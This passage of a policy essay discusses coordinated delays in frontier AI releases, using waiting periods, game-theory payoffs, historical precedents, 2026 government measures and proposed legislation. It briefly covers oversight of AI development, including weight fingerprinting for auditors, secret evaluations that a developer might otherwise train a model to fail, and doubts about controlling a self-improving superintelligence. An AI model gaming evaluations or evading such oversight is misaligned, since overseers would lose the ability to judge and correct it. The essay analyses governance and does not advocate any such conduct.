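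A waiting period is the only one of these remedies that directly restricts internal use. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones, far longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock calculate that 60 days would delay vastly superhuman AI by 126 days.

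A delay before internal use is more useful if the company spends it testing the model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days has passed. The fingerprint would stop the developer from testing one version and using another. Training could continue during the delay, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model.

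A wait may also narrow the internal-public gap, depending on when outsiders get the model. If a 14-day wait had begun when Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, its researchers could have put the model to work on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A 60-day wait would have delayed them until 25 April, more than two weeks after Project Glasswing's partners started using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, and proposes that companies release them to the public before using them for research at all. That order would give outsiders a chance to find flaws first, but it would also give the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it, so it would be safe only with effective safeguards.

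## What changes when developers or governments act together

If one company adopts a waiting period alone, its rivals can carry on. If several developers hold back the same kind of model, the delay can last much longer, because it ends only when someone outside the agreement catches up. For the abilities that GPT-5.5 shared with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restraint produced a delay of little more than two weeks. If OpenAI and the other leading American companies had joined in, the delay might have lasted almost five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

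An agreement can also include the developer most willing to release. Without one, that developer's judgement decides the matter for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Members of an agreement also share the lost income from holding back, and each loses less ground to its main competitors because a customer it turns away can't get the same thing from another member.

An agreement among all the leading companies makes a well-judged delay more effective, but the public may also lose more. When one company withholds a model, people can often buy something nearly as good elsewhere. An agreement removes that option, and some customers may then turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. If the members have all overestimated the danger, none of them will correct the mistake by releasing a model that turns out to be harmless, so a badly judged delay does more harm than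 it would if one company acted alone.

### When companies can keep an agreement

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked when competing AI companies could be expected to cooperate on safety. They worked at OpenAI, which had just begun its staged release of GPT-2. In their model, two companies each choose to cooperate or defect, and each company's payoff depends on both choices. The invented payoffs below apply this model to a release decision.

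| Payoff to one company | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 8 | −4 |
| It releases | 10 | 2 |

Both companies are better off if they both hold back (a payoff of 8 each) than if they both release (2 each). But each company gets a higher payoff by releasing, whatever its rival does, so a profit-seeking company would release even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

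Now suppose releasing reduces a company's payoff by 4 units through fines, lost customers or departing staff. The payoffs in the bottom row fall to 6 and −2. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 8p − 4(1 − p) and releasing is worth 6p − 2(1 − p), so holding back is the better choice if p is above 50%. If somebody also compensates a company that holds back alone, so that it loses 3 units instead of 4, the threshold drops to one third.

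Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this example. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other (a high p), gain a lot from cooperating (the 8), lose little if the other side defects (the −4), gain little more by defecting (the 10), and all expect to suffer if nobody cooperates (the 2). Trust and incentives reinforce each other, because a company will trust its rival more if it sees that the rival has less to gain from defecting.

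Companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, in which a company that cheated might get too far ahead for the others to retaliate. Close competition also makes agreement harder, because a small breach is enough to take the lead. In 2026, AI progress is fast and the leading companies are only months apart, so both problems are a concern.

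These factors suggest that an agreement on releases can work only if the developers able to build such a model are few enough to bargain with each other and each can tell if another breaks the agreement. It also needs an end date or a test that a model must pass before release. Without either, a company can't tell how much it stands to lose by joining, and the members may disagree about when the danger has passed. Scientists and engineers have tried similar agreements before, with mixed results.

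### Physicists and nuclear fission

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus could split when a neutron struck it. If each split released several new neutrons, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, to suggest that physicists keep such results private.

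Joliot-Curie's group published evidence of the new neutrons in *Nature* in March. Szilard and his colleagues then made a more formal proposal, but Joliot-Curie replied that it came too late because the American press had already heard about similar work. The physicists in New York gave up and published their own results. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of neutrons per fission that was high enough to make a chain reaction look feasible. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

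Szilard's plan met the condition that few actors be capable, since very few laboratories could do these experiments. It failed because Joliot-Curie refused to join, and his refusal alone made it pointless for the others to stay silent. He had no assurance that they would withhold their results, and he could lose credit for a great discovery if they published.

The war changed physicists' incentives to publish fission research. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before publishing them. The committee could ask authors to wait. The journals eventually printed the delayed papers with their original submission dates, so authors who cooperated lost time but kept their claim to priority. The scheme worked without a law, and it reduced what Askell and colleagues call exposure,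 the harm a party suffers if it cooperates and others don't.

Physicists' agreement to withhold fission research started too late to stop the *Physical Review* from announcing element 93, neptunium, in June 1940. But it hid the next step, the discovery of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The discoverers submitted papers in 1941 that were not published until 1946. Enrico Fermi had also reluctantly agreed to keep quiet about a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite in 1941 and got a discouraging result, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed the error. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because German officials also thought that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

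The silence itself gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The secrecy also outlasted its original purpose, which was to keep results from Nazi Germany. After Germany's defeat, the US government kept control of much of the field under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The scientists had set no end date for their scheme, and by then the decision to end the secrecy was no longer theirs.

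### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists had more success in 1974 with an agreement that had a clear next step. That July, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

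The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. For riskier experiments, these included weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence suggested the dangers were smaller than feared.

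Few laboratories had mastered the methods in 1974, and most depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules that followed. The laboratories also lost little by waiting a few months, since there was hardly any industry yet. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and participants at the meeting largely set aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions. But they did agree on a scale that matched precautions to risks, which AI developers still lack. Each laboratory could use it to work out what it had to do to resume work.

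The warning about mirror life came even earlier in a technology's development. Many molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought it was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

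Further meetings followed in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror organisms. Nobody is known to have made one. The restraint is still voluntary, with no treaty to enforce it, and researchers disagree about the stage of research at which it should begin. Few people want to ban single mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would help produce such drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

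Acting this early required little sacrifice because nobody had a finished product or investors waiting for one. Evo 2's developers had a similar advantage when they excluded dangerous viruses from their training data. A company that has spent heavily on training a general-purpose model has far more to lose, so AI developers would find it easier to agree on release conditions before they train the models.

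### Software flaws and the use of deadlines

Computer security researchers routinely practice a form of coordinated restraint called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, the two agree on a date, and the finder publishes the details once a patch is available. The finder also sets a deadline for publishing even if no patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has handled such reports since the 1980s, allows 45. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days, because secrecy then mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.

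Without a deadline, the maker would have little reason to hurry, because it pays for the repair while its customers bear most of the risk of leaving the flaw in place. Delay also gives others time to find the same flaw. According to Project Zero, makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Other pressures on software companies also grew over that period, so the deadline probably explains only part of the drop.

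Rival companies can jointly keep a security flaw secret for a while. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre and Meltdown, two serious weaknesses in the design of their processors. The chipmakers and the main operating system companies prepared fixes for a joint announcement on 9 January 2018. They kept the secret for seven months, but it came out six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, whose developers work in public. Even this well-run embargo left out important defenders, because Intel had told some large customers in advance but not the US government.

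Software flaws can go unpatched despite a disclosure deadline if too few people are available to fix them. Anthropic set a 90-day limit when it reported flaws found by Mythos Preview, but overworked open-source maintainers still left most of them unpatched. In vulnerability disclosure, the finder also enforces the deadline, whereas a developer that withholds a model usually sets its own terms and can change them. An agreement on AI releases could still borrow the practice of giving defenders a fixed period of advance access, after which a developer would be free to release the model.

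### What governments arranged in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary version of this. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The original window was 90 days, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The order explicitly does not authorise anyone to require a licence or approval for a release.

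The order also addressed repairing software flaws, which Project Glasswing found harder than discovering them. It directed agencies to form a clearinghouse that would keep different groups from scanning the same software, check the flaws they found and coordinate patches. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are sensible ways to help overloaded maintainers and excluded defenders, but their success will depend on money and staff, and the order provided no new funding.

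Before the new testing scheme, CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 3 August the White House declared the new framework final but did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether a participating developer could still share a model with foreign governments.

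There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. Hiding the rules is harder to justify. A company that doesn't know what its rivals have promised can't tell whether they have kept their promises, so a common scheme loses one of its main benefits.

The June ban that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone helps explain Conner's phrase. The Commerce Department imposed the ban on 12 June through an export control directive, which covered even foreign nationals living in the United States, Fortune (2026) reported. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards prompted the ban, and Anthropic described that weakness as narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and customers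 got access back the next day.

The directive was binding, but it stopped only one company for 18 days while its competitors kept selling, so it was not coordination and had most of the drawbacks of unilateral restraint. It may still have made the voluntary framework more effective, because other developers had seen what the government could do to a company whose model alarmed it. A similar directive would be nearly useless against an open-weight model, because American export rules generally do not apply to material that is already public.

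On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that companies should set up: controls on dangerous abilities during training and deployment, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

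Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. None of the four layers commits a company to delay a model or gives the other companies a remedy if one cheats.

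Experience in other industries suggests that this is a serious weakness. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on behalf of their owners, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, which they suggest may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and punish offenders. The accord mentions possible future laws but currently has no such regulator behind it.

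The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need approval to release a model, so the Commission will often act only after release.

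The EU AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some documentation requirements, but not those capable enough to pose "systemic risk". It also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The European Commission could therefore fine a Chinese developer or order it to take down an official download page, but it could not remove the copies people had already made.

Contacts between the United States and China have produced much less. During the Chinese president's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help governments deal with an accident or a runaway agent, but it doesn't limit what either country's developers release. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two countries use their existing AI talks to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and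 prepare ways to verify them.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Does it cover open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and testing framework | No | Possibly, if a developer submits one before publishing it, but the rules are secret |
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, for 18 days | No, only two hosted models |
| White House accord | No | Only those of the six signatories |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for the most capable, but it can't recall copies |
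| US–China hotline | No limits on release | No |

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asked for tools that would make it possible to slow all the leading developers at once, which none of these arrangements can do. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is or whether the time had come to act.

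Support for the letter was broad but uneven. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including Google DeepMind. That is roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of the companies' staff, based on employee totals from LinkedIn. Several of the companies' most senior researchers signed, but xAI was notably absent. The letter is good evidence that many people close to the work want a coordinated option. It provides little evidence about whether their employers would accept a particular limit, since a company can endorse research into tools while giving up almost nothing.

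Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thought the effort could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for understating the danger. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the extra time was meant to allow, would be much use against a superintelligent AI that was improving itself.

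### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei's November essay is more specific and outlines a federal law for companies at the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check the companies' safety practices from inside.

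The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a stronger model for research, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's two further conditions are that the federal law set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas, and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed the law. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

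A law like this would change the payoffs in Askell and colleagues' model. It would punish a company for releasing too early and reassure each company that its American rivals faced the same rule. Much would depend on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined another proposal for compulsory federal testing and found that the evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it makes the rule's strength depend on the agency's staffing. If five companies submit models in the same month and the agency can properly test only two, the other three could be released without proper testing.

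### Would it entrench the leaders?

Critics object that leading companies would benefit from rules they helped to write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition pushes developers towards recklessness, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

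Compulsory tests and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Legislators could limit this by applying the rules only above a high level of capability or spending, which would exempt nearly all small developers. A limit on progress is harder to make neutral because it tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies. A company already using its strongest model internally when the limit took effect would keep that advantage while its rivals waited. Karpf's point is therefore a strong argument against letting Anthropic or any other developer set the pace, but not against letting a legislature set it after hearing from people with no commercial interest in the outcome.

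### Would it be legal, and could anyone check?

An agreement among the companies could violate competition law. Geoff Penington, who signed the employees' letter while at OpenAI, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems. American courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back a product, and a good motive may not be enough to defend them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. An agreement to share test results or use a common standard would be easier to defend than one to delay sales. A law would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same rule are not making an agreement with each other.

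Checking compliance is easier for releases than for development. Outsiders can see that a company has put a model on sale or published its weights, but they can't easily see when a training run began, what a company's agents are working on, or whether a supposedly new model is an old one with extra training. An agreement that covers only releases is therefore easier to enforce, but it leaves companies free to race in private. Resident evaluators could help check development inside the United States, if they had better access than METR had at Anthropic. No comparable arrangement exists between the United States and China.

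Lifland doubts that regulators could reliably judge which models are too dangerous, given how little anyone knows about measuring the risk. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Such a cap might be simpler to verify than a safety judgement because it limits a quantity, but inspectors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same chips.

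### The gap that open-weight developers could fill

The hardest objection to any purely American scheme is that foreign developers would carry on. Even if all six signatories of the accord had started withholding models as capable as Mythos Preview in April, GLM-5.3 would still have ended the delay at the end of August. The delay would have lasted months, but Anthropic thought repairing the world's software might take years.

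Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can lengthen that lead, for example by tightening export controls on advanced chips. Lifland replies that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal between the two countries is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

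They disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. A few months may be enough to repair the most important software before a hacking tool spreads, but not to learn how to control an AI far more capable than people. Chip controls may also make a deal harder to reach, since China is unlikely to welcome restraint from a country trying to hold it back. But the controls might also give the United States something to offer in return.

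For hacking tools, a much narrower agreement might be enough. Only a few developers publish open-weight models close to the frontier, and Z.ai has already delayed one by two weeks and given selected partners early access. Developers in both countries could promise that if a model was capable enough to pass an agreed test of exploit-building, they would give defenders access to it for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, before publishing its weights. Each developer would know in advance how long it had to wait, and everyone would see a breach as soon as the weights were published. The promise would still depend on honest testing before publication, and on each developer believing that the others would wait.
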